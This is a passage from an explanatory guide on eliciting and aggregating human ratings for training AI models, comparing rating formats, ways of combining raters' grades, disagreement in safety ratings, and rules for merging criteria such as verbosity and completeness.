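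The share is a poor measure of distance from the boundary because it stops changing once everyone agrees. A 400-word reply to the chicken question and a 900-word one may both get a share of 0, although the second is much worse. A model whose replies are all far too long would then get no credit for cutting one from 900 words to 400. Polling is most informative near the boundary, where people disagree.

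### Asking about lengths

In interval estimation, the rater gives the whole suitable range in one answer. The form could ask, "What range of lengths is suitable for a reply to someone who asks what temperature to roast a chicken at?" Each rater answers only once per request, because the range shows whether any given length is suitable. For "not too verbose", only the upper end counts, because the lower end is about replies that are too short.

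The ranges people give are often wide. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which people gave the lowest and highest probability that each of ten phrases could stand for. The median width of the range was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and more than 0.5 for "possible". Each range came from one person, so the vagueness doesn't come only from disagreement between people.

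Raters who give an interval must also decide how strict to be. One may name the longest reply that is clearly fine, while another names the longest that is even slightly defensible. For the curve in the first section, which falls from 1 at 60 words to 0 at 260, those answers would be 60 and almost 260. The developer can solve this by asking for both points, "Up to what length is a reply clearly fine, and from what length is it clearly too long?" The developer can then draw a straight line between the rater's two points, although the straight line is the developer's own assumption.

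People may also be bad at imagining what 120 words look like, so it helps to show sample replies of several lengths. Even then, their answers cover only length, so a padded reply and a dense one with the same word count get the same grade.

In reverse rating, the rater sees a grade, such as 0.5, and a question like "Which of these replies is halfway between clearly fine and clearly too verbose?" The rater then picks a reply from a set, or moves a slider through versions of one reply at different lengths. Norwich and Turksen did something similar with a wooden figure of a man whose height people could adjust. In one task, people saw the figure and marked how tall it was on a line. In the reverse task, they saw a mark on the line and adjusted the figure to match it. Each person rated each case at least nine times. The two methods seemed to give the same curve, but Rapoport and colleagues note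 that the published account didn't include a detailed comparison.

In reverse rating, the rater is given a grade and picks the reply that best fits it. Five grades therefore take five judgements, plus repeats, however many replies the developer eventually wants to score. But the format assumes an interval scale, because it only makes sense if the rater understands 0.5 as a distance between two landmarks. Raters may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them, so the grades should come up in an unpredictable order, with other tasks in between. Reverse rating is probably best used as a check. If a rater gives a 120-word reply 0.7 and later picks a 200-word reply as the best example of 0.7, the grades are not consistent enough to train on.

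In the last format that deals with lengths, the rater draws the membership function: "For each length on this chart, mark how well 'not too verbose' describes a reply of that length." Marking ten points gives a complete curve in a few minutes. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay warn that answers are likely to vary a lot from person to person when nobody repeats the task, and that the rater needs to know what a membership function is. Software can suggest shapes and show the consequences of each, though a suggestion may influence the answer. This format suits a developer who wants to write down a first guess and then test it on other people.

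### Comparing two replies by degree

In a graded pairwise comparison, the rater judges which of two replies a description such as "not too verbose" fits better, and how much better. The rater answers by moving an arrow from the middle of a line towards that reply. A small move means a slight difference, and a move all the way to the end means a very large one. In an ordinary preference judgement, the rater only picks a winner and doesn't indicate the size of the difference.

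To turn the answers into a score for each reply, Rapoport and colleagues treat the line as running from 0 to 1. If R is how far the arrow lies towards the first reply, the difference between the two replies is:

D = 2R − 1

D is 0 when the arrow stays in the middle and 1 when it goes all the way to the first reply. Each reply's score is its average difference from all the replies in the set, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. Here is an invented example with chicken replies of 60, 120 and 260 words:

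| | against 60 words | against 120 words | against 260 words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 120 words | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 260 words | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |

These scores preserve the gaps the rater indicated. The 60-word reply scores 0.3 higher than the 120-word reply, which scores 0.6 higher than the 260-word reply.

The gaps are meaningful only if the rater's answers are consistent. Suppose reply A beats B by more than D beats E, and B beats C by more than E beats F. Then A must beat C by more than D beats F. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay list this among the conditions for an interval scale. A simpler condition on their list is that a rater who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A developer can check these conditions in the data. If a rater often breaks them, the replies don't lie on a single scale for that person, perhaps because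 the rater judges padding in one pair and length in the next.

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, ran such checks in two experiments with words like "doubtful", "probable" and "likely". People saw probabilities as coloured areas on spinners like those in board games, and judged how much better a word described one spinner than another. Their answers met the conditions well. The resulting curves differed a lot between people but were stable for each person. The researchers then showed people one spinner and two words, and asked how much better one word described it than the other. The curves from the first task predicted these answers satisfactorily.

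Wallsten and Budescu concede in their later review that this is a fairly weak test, since the two tasks are so alike. They describe a harder test in which people saw two probabilities, in words or numbers, and quickly picked the larger or the smaller. A model that included each person's membership functions predicted reaction times 70 percent better than the same kind of model without them. This suggests the functions capture something about how people understand the words, beyond how they fill in a form.

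The main drawback is cost. Comparing every pair among *n* replies takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements:

| Replies | Direct ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |

The difference is larger than the table shows, because each comparison involves two texts. A spinner takes a second to look at, but a rater who compares every pair of 20 long replies has to read or recall a reply 380 times. Ranking takes less work. The rater picks the best of six replies, then the best of the remaining five, and so on. Five choices settle the order of all 15 pairs, but they don't show how much better one reply is than another.

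### Do ratings and comparisons give the same curve?

Rapoport and colleagues had the same people use both formats, which is the best way to find out what the format changes. They divided 20 graduate students into four groups of five. Each group judged a different set of five phrases, drawn from 13 that included "possible", "likely", "rather unlikely" and "very probable". Each student had a practice session and two data sessions, usually a day or two apart.

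For each phrase, the researchers used six probabilities, again shown on spinners without any numbers. Each session had these parts:

- Direct rating: the student saw one phrase and one spinner, and moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. Each combination came up twice, which made 60 trials.
- Graded comparison: the student saw one phrase and two spinners, and moved the arrow towards the better match. With 15 pairs for each phrase, this took 75 trials.
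- Ranking: the student put all six spinners in order for each phrase, twice.

Half the students began with direct rating and half with comparison, and they switched the order for the last session. Ranking always came at the end.

Both formats gave stable curves. The researchers correlated each student's results from the two sessions, and the average correlation was 0.86 for direct rating, comparison and ranking. Most curves also had sensible shapes. About 90 percent rose steadily, fell steadily or had a single peak, allowing for occasional small reversals. Nearly all the curves that rose or fell steadily went in the right direction, rising for phrases such as "likely" and falling for phrases such as "unlikely".

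The students differed substantially, even on the same phrase in the same format. For "possible", some students' curves rose across the range, others fell, and many peaked in the middle. Rapoport and colleagues conclude that averaging across the students would be meaningless, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pool ratings.

The two formats produced curves of much the same shape for the same person and phrase, but often at different heights. In 52 of the 100 cases, the directly rated curve was higher at five or more of the six points. The comparison curve was higher in 11 cases, and neither was clearly higher in the other 37. The directly rated curve tended to be higher for every phrase except "possible". A higher curve means that more probabilities count as partly described by the phrase, so the phrases looked fuzzier under direct rating.

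If the same thing happens with replies, the same person might give a 120-word answer 0.7 by direct rating and 0.55 by comparison. A cutoff chosen for one format would then be wrong for the other, and a data set that mixed the two would contain score differences unrelated to the replies.

To see which curve was more accurate, the researchers checked both against each student's own ranking, because they considered putting things in order the easiest task. Comparison agreed with the ranking slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.88 against 0.82 for direct rating, and it agreed better for 15 of the 20 students. In the 33 cases where the two formats disagreed noticeably about the order, comparison was closer to the ranking in 24 and direct rating in seven, with two ties.

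This evidence only modestly favours comparison. Ranking is a form of comparison, so it may share whatever biases comparison has. The difference in height is also less certain than the difference in order, because the researchers had to rescale the curves to compare them, and they say the assumption behind the rescaling can't be tested. They also told students to move the arrow by a distance that reflected their "confidence in that judgment", but then explained the distance as how much better one spinner fitted. A student could be completely confident that one spinner was slightly better, so a form for raters should ask only about the size of the difference.

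Rapoport and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The meaning of a vague phrase may change with how people are asked about it, or it may stay fairly fixed while matching it to an internal number scale adds errors that make direct ratings more alike. They find the second explanation more sensible, though they can't tell from their data which is right. They think direct rating will often be good enough in practice, because it takes much less work and the results are not very different.

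### Comparisons can't say what is enough

Comparisons between replies don't show whether any of them is acceptable, however carefully the rater makes them. The three chicken replies above have scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. As with the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same number to all three doesn't change how they compare, and the size of the unit is arbitrary too. Zero on this scale is the average of the set. If the developer adds three very long replies, all the original scores go up, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original replies.

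Two raters with quite different standards can therefore give identical comparisons:

| Reply | Comparison score | Strict rater's grade | Lenient rater's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 words | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 260 words | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In both columns of grades, the replies are in the same order and the second gap is twice as large as the first. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the strict rater would reject the 260-word reply as a clear failure, while the lenient rater would pass it as a bit long but acceptable. More comparisons among these replies wouldn't reveal this disagreement. Asking raters only which reply is better, and not by how much, reveals even less, because one person's judgement of one pair then doesn't show the relative size of the gap.

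This limit applies to any goal that contains "too" or "enough". A model could win every comparison on verbosity because the other replies are more verbose, and still write replies that are far too long. It could also keep scoring higher by shortening replies that were already short enough, as with a negative weight on verbosity. Raters can answer "no difference" when both replies are fine only if the form allows it and the question is about acceptability.

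To fix this, the rater can also grade two of the replies directly, ideally one near each end of the ranking. If the 60-word reply gets 1 and the 260-word reply gets 0.1, adding 0.6 to each score converts it to a grade, which gives the 120-word reply 0.7. For 20 replies, this adds two direct ratings to the 190 comparisons. Those two ratings determine the whole scale, so it's worth asking for each of them more than once.

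A second remedy is to find a reply that the rater considers just acceptable and include it in the comparisons. Any reply the rater prefers to it is then good enough. This takes less work if the developer only needs to know whether a reply is good enough, because each new reply needs only one comparison. If raters disagree about which reply is just acceptable, each rater needs a different reference reply.

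### When more than one answer seems reasonable

A rater may think that "too verbose" and "not too verbose" are both reasonable verdicts on the 120-word chicken reply. A yes-or-no form makes the rater pick one anyway, which researchers call forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied the effects of forced choice when a developer wants to replace human raters with a language-model judge. Developers usually have several people rate a set of responses, reduce their ratings to one correct label for each response, and choose the judge that agrees with those labels most often. This works badly if people and judges tend to choose differently when two ratings seem reasonable.

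An invented example shows how. Suppose 30 percent of people think that only "fine" is a reasonable verdict on a reply, 10 percent think that only "too verbose" is, and 60 percent would accept either. When a form makes them choose, a quarter of that last group say "too verbose". The result is 10 + 15 = 25 percent for "too verbose". Now consider two judges, each of which the developer runs many times on the same reply:

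| | Says "too verbose" under forced choice | Marks "too verbose" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 70% |
| Judge A | 55% | 70% |
| Judge B | 25% | 25% |

Judge A finds the same verdicts reasonable as people do, in the same proportions, but it picks "too verbose" three quarters of the time when it finds both reasonable. Judge B never marks both verdicts as reasonable. Judge B looks perfect and Judge A looks poor under forced choice, but the response sets show the opposite. If the developer wants to catch every reply that at least half of people could reasonably call too verbose, only Judge A catches this one.

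Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. They chose judges by the standard method, forced choice, and by their own method, which uses response sets. Judges chosen by forced choice performed as much as 31 percent worse than those chosen by response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains more of the reasoning. It separates three reasons why ratings vary: people interpret an item differently, they make careless mistakes, and they have to pick one option when several seem reasonable. The developer wants to know only about the first. The paper looks at two uses of a judge, deciding what to filter out and estimating how common a property is, and finds that the best judge by the standard method can be among the worst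 when response sets are taken into account.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, existing evaluations mostly use forced choice, so in the earlier version Guerdan and colleagues proposed a way to infer response sets from forced choices. This requires an estimate of how people choose when two answers seem reasonable, and a poor estimate would give poor response sets. Second, they treat people's response sets as the truth that a judge should match. A developer who only wants to know what users would say when pressed has less reason to change the form.

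Collecting response sets is easy in a new project. A yes-or-no question needs only a third option, "maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Without that instruction, some raters will use "maybe" to mean "I don't know" or "I haven't read it properly". On a five-point scale, raters can mark every point that fits. If many of them mark both 2 and 3 on the same replies, the anchors for those two points are probably too close together.

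A double mark doesn't show why the rater hesitated. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a related workshop paper, distinguishes two causes that can each leave a rater with two reasonable answers. The instructions may lack context, or a concept such as "stereotype" may be vague. The developer should supply any missing context, but double marks that come from vagueness are worth keeping. They show only that a reply is borderline, so the developer still needs a grade to learn how far the reply meets the criterion.

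### Matching the format to the purpose

Direct rating is the sensible default for most training projects because it gives every reply a grade and needs only one judgement per reply. A small set of graded comparisons can check the ratings. For example, a rater who has graded 300 replies can then compare six of them in every possible pair, which adds only 15 judgements. If the comparisons rank the six differently from the ratings, or show very different gaps between them, the developer should look at the anchors before collecting more data. The other formats are better for narrower jobs.

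| What the developer needs | Format | Judgements per rater | What the answers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for many replies on a small budget | Direct rating with anchors | 20 for 20 replies, 40 if each comes up twice | Order, and gaps only if a check supports them |
| The share of people who would accept a reply | Yes-or-no polling | 20 for 20 replies, with about 84 raters for a precise share | How many people accept it, not how good it is |
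| A quick curve for length or another measurable quantity | Interval estimation with two landmarks | One answer per request | The two landmarks, with an assumed line between them |
| A check that grades keep the same meaning | Reverse rating | One per grade tested, plus repeats | Whether the rater uses the scale steadily |
| A first guess from someone who knows the method | Drawing the curve | One curve per request | A starting point to test on other people |
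| The order of a few replies on a small budget | Ranking | Five choices for six replies | Order only |
| Fine differences between a few important replies | Graded pairwise comparison | 15 for six replies, 190 for 20 | Order and gaps, but not what is enough |
| Human ratings for choosing a judge | Response sets | 20 for 20 replies | Which verdicts people find reasonable |

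## Combining the judgements of different people

One rater's grades reflect one person's standards, so developers usually ask several people and combine their answers. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and five raters grade answers of different lengths for "not too verbose". These grades are invented:

| Words | Amir | Beth | Carlos | Dana | Eve | Mean | Median | Share at 0.5 or above |
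|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last column shows the share of raters who gave each answer at least 0.5. This share is 0.2 for both the 400-word answer and the 800-word one, although all five raters think the longer answer is worse. A model trained on it would get no extra reward for cutting an answer from 800 words to 400. The share can also change a lot when a grade near the cutoff changes slightly. If Eve gave the 800-word answer 0.4 instead of 0.5, its share would drop from 0.2 to 0, while its mean would only drop from 0.10 to 0.08.

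The median is the middle grade when the five are in order. It separates the 400-word answer from the 800-word one, and one unusual rater has little effect on it. Eve could give the 400-word answer any grade from 0.3 to 1 and the median would stay at 0.3. But the median is 1 for both the 50-word and 100-word answers, even though Beth and Dana marked the 100-word answer down. It can also jump when opinion splits. Suppose three raters give a reply 1 and two give it 0. If one of the three switches to 0, the median falls from 1 to 0, while the mean only falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

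The mean keeps the most detail here, but it gives Eve a lot of influence. Without her, the 400-word answer would average 0.25 instead of 0.38. Whether she should have that influence depends on why her grades are so different.

### Why grades spread out

A rater may find a reply borderline, as Amir apparently does when he gives the 400-word answer 0.4. People may also have different standards, so that Eve is happy with a length that Dana finds tiresome. Or they may agree about the reply but use the numbers differently. Dana and Amir could have the same opinion of the 200-word answer, even though she gives it 0.4 and he gives it 0.8, if Dana saves high grades for nearly perfect replies.

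The developer can't distinguish between these explanations using the table, because it contains only one grade per person per reply. They also need repeated ratings and shared anchor items.

For repeated ratings, each person rates the same reply again a few days later. If Amir gives the 400-word answer 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.4, he consistently finds it borderline. Scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 would mean that he has no settled view or isn't paying attention. Repeats also show how large a gap between two people has to be before it is likely to be more than noise. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people answer about a thousand survey questions on an 11-point scale, and asked about twenty of the questions twice. On average, a person's second answer was 1.54 points away from the first, or about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The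 steadiest person moved by less than half a point and the least steady by more than four. If the carpet raters are like these people, the gap of 0.1 between Amir and Beth could easily be noise, but Eve's 0.9 for the 400-word answer probably isn't, since nobody else went above 0.4.

Shared anchor items are replies that every rater grades and that nobody could reasonably disagree about. A 3,000-word answer about the carpet would do for the bottom of the scale. If Eve gives it 0, she uses the whole scale, and her 0.5 for 800 words is a real opinion. If she gives it 0.5 as well, she probably never goes below the middle. The developer can then rescale her grades:

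adjusted grade = (grade − low) / (high − low)

Here *low* and *high* are her grades for the clearly bad and clearly good anchor items. With a low of 0.5 and a high of 1, her five grades become 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. The mean for the 800-word answer falls from 0.10 to 0. Using the 800-word answer itself as the bottom anchor would be a mistake, because the formula would then turn her 0.5 into 0 even if she really finds 800 words half acceptable.

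Anchor items at the two ends don't show how someone uses the middle of the scale, and a borderline reply can't be an anchor item because people disagree about it. A question in a different format can help. For example, the developer can ask Dana how long an answer about the carpet can be and still be clearly fine. If she says 200 words, her 0.4 for the 200-word answer comes from how she uses numbers. If she says 80, she has a stricter standard than the others.

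### More raters or more ratings?

Repeats are good for diagnosis but a poor use of the rest of the budget. Let *B* be the variance between people's settled grades for a reply, and *W* the variance of one person's grades around their own settled grade. If *m* raters each grade the reply *n* times, the standard error of the mean is:

√((B + W/n) / m)

Repeating the question reduces only the *W* part. Suppose people's settled grades have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each person's noise has one of 0.15, so that *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.0225:

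| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.06 |

Fifteen extra ratings from the same five people hardly help, while fifteen from new people cut the error in half.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reward models that learn from comparisons. It gives an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. This limit shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed number of raters it stays above zero, however many examples each rater judges. For a fixed number of examples, the limit is lowest when a newly drawn rater judges each one.

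Following this advice strictly would leave a project with too little data on each rater to distinguish a lenient person from one who never uses low grades. A sensible compromise is to recruit many raters, give them all the same small set of anchor items and a few repeats, and spread the remaining replies thinly among them.

### What should Eve count for?

If Eve's repeated grades are erratic, the developer should drop them. The developer shouldn't check for this by comparing her with other raters, because a careful person with unusual standards would fail. For the safety ratings described in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people and removed 19, for reasons such as spending suspiciously little time on the task or giving every conversation the same label. By contrast, the HelpSteer2 team dropped raters who often disagreed with the rest, which would probably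 have removed Eve however careful she was.

If Eve is careful and simply likes long answers, the weight her grades should get depends on whose judgement the score is meant to represent. If people like her make up a fifth of the users, the plain mean gives her grades the right weight. But five raters are too few to show how common her standard is. If a larger survey found that only 5 percent of users shared it, the developer could give her grades a weight of 0.05 and the average of the other four a weight of 0.95. The 400-word answer would then get 0.28 instead of 0.38.

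Another idea is to give more weight to people who are more certain. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, tested this by asking 350 people about 30 future events, such as whether Egypt would release certain journalists by a given date. Each person gave a best guess at the probability, plus a lowest and a highest plausible value. Lyon weighted each best guess by 1 minus the width of that person's range. Compared with equal weights, this improved the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, by 7.64 percent on average. Using the midpoint of each range instead of the best guess improved it by only 4.82 percent, so it is worth asking for a best guess as well as a range.

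For the 800-word answer, suppose Eve says her grade could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, while the other four each give a range of 0 to 0.1. Her weight is then 0.6 and each of theirs is 0.9, so weighting lowers the mean from 0.10 to about 0.07.

Lyon justifies the weights on the grounds that people with more specific evidence give narrower ranges and more accurate forecasts. That reasoning could apply to a precise criterion such as "states the correct maximum daily dose", but it doesn't apply to "not too verbose", because no later event shows who was right. A narrow range may then come from someone who has thought carefully about the reply or from someone who is sure about everything, and the second person would gain influence for no good reason.

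### What averaging leaves out

Eve's grades can be useful even to a developer who doesn't want to adopt her standards. She is so lenient that a 0.5 from her is a bad sign. In the table, the other four give 0 to the answer that she gives 0.5. Anyone who knew her habits could use her grade to predict the others' grades, but in an average her 0.5 counts the same as a 0.5 from Dana.

Kagrecha and colleagues tested how much a program can gain by learning such habits. They split their 39 raters into groups of 20 and 19. They then compared two methods of using answers from a few people in the first group to predict what share of the second group's answers fell at or below each point on the scale.

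Regularized averaging takes the answers of the few people sampled and pulls the result towards the usual pattern, so that a handful of odd answers don't have too much effect. For each point *y* on the scale:

predicted share at or below y = γ × (usual share at or below y) + (1 − γ) × (share of the sampled raters at or below y)

The researchers chose the weight γ by trying several values. For the other method, supervised learning, they trained a small neural network on questions paired with the second group's answers, then tested it on new questions.

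| Answer scale | How many fewer people the network needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Almost no saving (about 17 people instead of 18) |
| 5 points | About 44% (about 10 people instead of 18) |
| 11 points | About 54% |

The pattern follows from the formula for averaging. To predict the share of grades at or below some point, averaging counts how many sampled raters' grades were at or below it and ignores how far below they were. Suppose a developer wants to know how many people would grade a carpet answer below 0.5, and has only Dana's grades. She gives the 200-word answer 0.4 and the 800-word answer 0. Averaging treats these grades the same, since both are below 0.5. But Dana is strict. Everyone else gives the 200-word answer 0.6 or more, while three of the other four also give the 800-word answer 0. A network can learn from past questions what Dana's grades imply about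 other people's.

Yes-or-no judgements give much less information. Dana says "no" to 200, 400 and 800 words alike, and Eve says "yes" to all five answers, so her judgements don't distinguish between any of them. No method of combining the judgements can recover this missing information.

Kagrecha and colleagues argue that this matters for AI training because many projects already ask raters how much better one response is than another, then keep only which one won or whether they tied. To match this practice, the researchers had the methods predict only the share of people on each side. The network still needed 29 percent fewer people with five-point answers and 36 percent fewer with 11-point answers.

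Training the network also requires questions that a larger group has already answered. In the researchers' example of 10,000 questions, averaging with 20 people per question takes 200,000 answers. The network needs 14 people per question, or 140,000 answers, plus 20,000 for training, so it takes 20 percent fewer answers in total.

The explanation should hold for most graded judgements, but the percentages come from a single data set that differs from an AI rating project. The questions concerned social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations, and nobody graded an AI's replies. All the raters were from Thailand, and most were students or freelancers. Everyone answered every question, while raters in a large project usually see only a small part of the data, which makes their habits harder to learn. The researchers produced the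 two-point and five-point answers by merging points on the 11-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered a real yes-or-no form. They also didn't train a reward model on the results.

Finer scales are not always better. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that people given a hundred-point scale might only answer in steps of five or ten.

### Does an average of different people's grades mean anything?

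Rapoport and colleagues, whose students graded probability phrases, thought it would be meaningless to average across them. There are two separate problems.

One problem with averaging is that people's curves can have different shapes, as the students' curves for "possible" did. The average of a rising curve and a falling one can be nearly flat, which describes neither person. The carpet raters don't have this problem, because all five give lower grades to longer answers.

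The other problem is that people's units may differ. Nothing guarantees that a gap of 0.2 means as much to Dana as it does to Amir. This is harmless when everyone puts the replies in the same order, since the average will then have that order too, but it can decide the result when they don't. Suppose Amir and Dana grade a short, padded reply and a longer reply with no padding:

| | Padded reply | Longer reply |
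|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dana | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Dana, if she used more of the scale | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean with those grades | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The padded reply wins with Dana's first set of grades and loses with her second, although her opinion could be the same in both cases.

Developers have three ways to respond. The first is to give everyone common anchors. Celsius temperatures are comparable because people agreed on fixed points for the scale, and a rating form can do the same with example replies that score 0, 0.5 and 1. Like rescaling Eve's grades, this makes people's units more alike. But people can agree on what the numbers mean and still want different things from a reply.

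Developers can also predict the whole distribution of grades, as Kagrecha and colleagues do. Instead of giving the 400-word answer 0.38, the developer records that four raters in five gave it 0.4 or less and one gave it 0.9. This doesn't assume that people's units match, because it only describes how they answer the form. It also distinguishes lukewarm agreement from sharp disagreement. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60 percent approval. On a graded scale, answers about abortion would probably cluster at the two ends, and those about traffic near the middle.

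Training still needs a single number, but the developer can choose how to calculate it to suit the goal. For length, the mean may be fine. For caution, a developer might prefer the highest grade that at least 80 percent of people would give or exceed, so that a reply can't score well if a sizeable minority finds it reckless. If the grades for the 200-word answer had been about caution, this method would give 0.6, compared with a mean of 0.70.

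The third option is to use separate curves for different groups, or even for different people. Barreto and colleagues give an argument for this. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, a model that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49 percent of people every time. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. A model whose answers depend on who is asking can disappoint people less often.

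One proposed reward model has two parts. The first scores each response on a set of features shared by all users, and the second contains one person's weights for those features. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The model learns the features from everyone's comparisons, after which a new user needs to judge only a few pairs to get their own weights. For example, Eve's weights might favour thoroughness and Dana's brevity, though the learned features needn't match such simple descriptions.

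Separate curves have a drawback when people agree. Barreto and colleagues show that a model that distinguishes between users may then need more training examples than one shared model to reach the same accuracy, with no added benefit. Individual weights seem reasonable for verbosity, since giving long answers to a user who likes them harms nobody, but they are riskier for caution because the users who want the least caution may need it most.

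### When raters disagree about safety

Common anchors and shared training don't always make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored eight factors using the same instructions and a calibrated rubric. Their agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when little of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable.

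The raters disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a reliable grade, and least about responses concerning ADHD. Some raters consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

A steady gap like that could come from different use of the scale, so the ratings alone don't prove that the psychiatrists had different standards. The interviews are better evidence, because each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one paid particular attention to culture. If the first gives a response 1 and the second gives it 5, the mean of 3 matches neither approach. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises". They argue that more raters wouldn't remove the disagreement, which is right if it comes from different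 clinical philosophies. But more raters would show how common each philosophy is, which is impossible to tell from three people.

What should a developer do about disagreement like this? Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, say that the remedy depends on the cause, and distinguish three:

- Operational failure: raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, for example by judging the user's message when the form asks about the AI's reply. The remedy is better training and quality control.
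- Policy ambiguity: the instructions allow more than one reading. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a reply may quote such language in order to teach people about it. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions.
- Value pluralism: raters understand the instructions and have different views about what is harmful. The developer then has to decide how to take those views into account.

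A majority vote hides all three. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the last two are also hard to separate, because clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between people's values.

One method builds a small model of each rater from the labels that person has already given. Raters aren't asked to explain their labels, since that takes time and people often misreport their reasons. A program first marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. The rater's model then learns which concepts, alone or together, lead that person to say "unsafe". Every rater's model uses the same concepts, so the developer can compare the models directly. If one rater's model relies on concepts in the user's message and another's only on those in the reply, the first rater has probably misunderstood the task. In tests on labels from language models, these small models predicted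 more than 80 percent of the labels correctly. Because they work with safe-or-unsafe labels, they show which concepts lead a rater to say "unsafe" but not how serious the rater thinks a problem is.

Oesterling and colleagues also applied the method to people's ratings in DICES, and report that demographic groups differed systematically in which safety concerns they put first. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES for such comparisons. Most rating projects have three to five people judge each item. In the part of DICES that Aroyo and colleagues describe in detail, each of the 104 raters kept in the dataset judged all 350 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The raters all lived in the United States, and the recruitment aimed for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups. Aroyo and colleagues published the distribution of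 votes for each group, and a trust and safety expert gave every conversation a reference label. A developer can repeatedly draw five of the raters at random to see how often a small panel would have reached a different verdict.

It is less clear which groups should have their own curves. A group's average is most informative when its members agree with each other, but Aroyo and colleagues found that which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters had the largest share who chose the most popular answer. The raters could answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each safety question, so the distributions show how many people objected to a conversation but not how strongly.

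A developer can postpone the choice of groups by storing an anonymous rater number with every grade. Barreto and colleagues point out that this requires little extra, because a project already has the information when it collects the ratings. If the developer stores only the averages, nobody can later rescale Eve's grades, change how much they count or check whether other raters share her standards.

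## Combining several criteria into one score

Developers rarely train on a single criterion. Someone with red wine on the carpet wants a short answer that still covers everything they need to do, and a longer answer usually does better on completeness and worse on length. Suppose the answers of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words keep their mean grades for "not too verbose", and also get invented grades for "complete enough" of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. Training needs one number for each answer, so the developer has to choose a rule that turns two grades, *a* and *b*, into one score:

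- Weighted mean: (w₁a + w₂b) / (w₁ + w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two criteria
- Minimum: min(a, b), the lower of the two grades
- Product: a × b
- Łukasiewicz rule: max(0, a + b − 1), which starts from 1, subtracts the shortfall on each criterion and stops at 0
- Gate: 0 if an essential criterion falls below a cutoff, and otherwise the weighted mean

This table uses equal weights. The gate treats completeness as essential, with a cutoff of 0.5.

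| Words | Not too verbose | Complete enough | Mean | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
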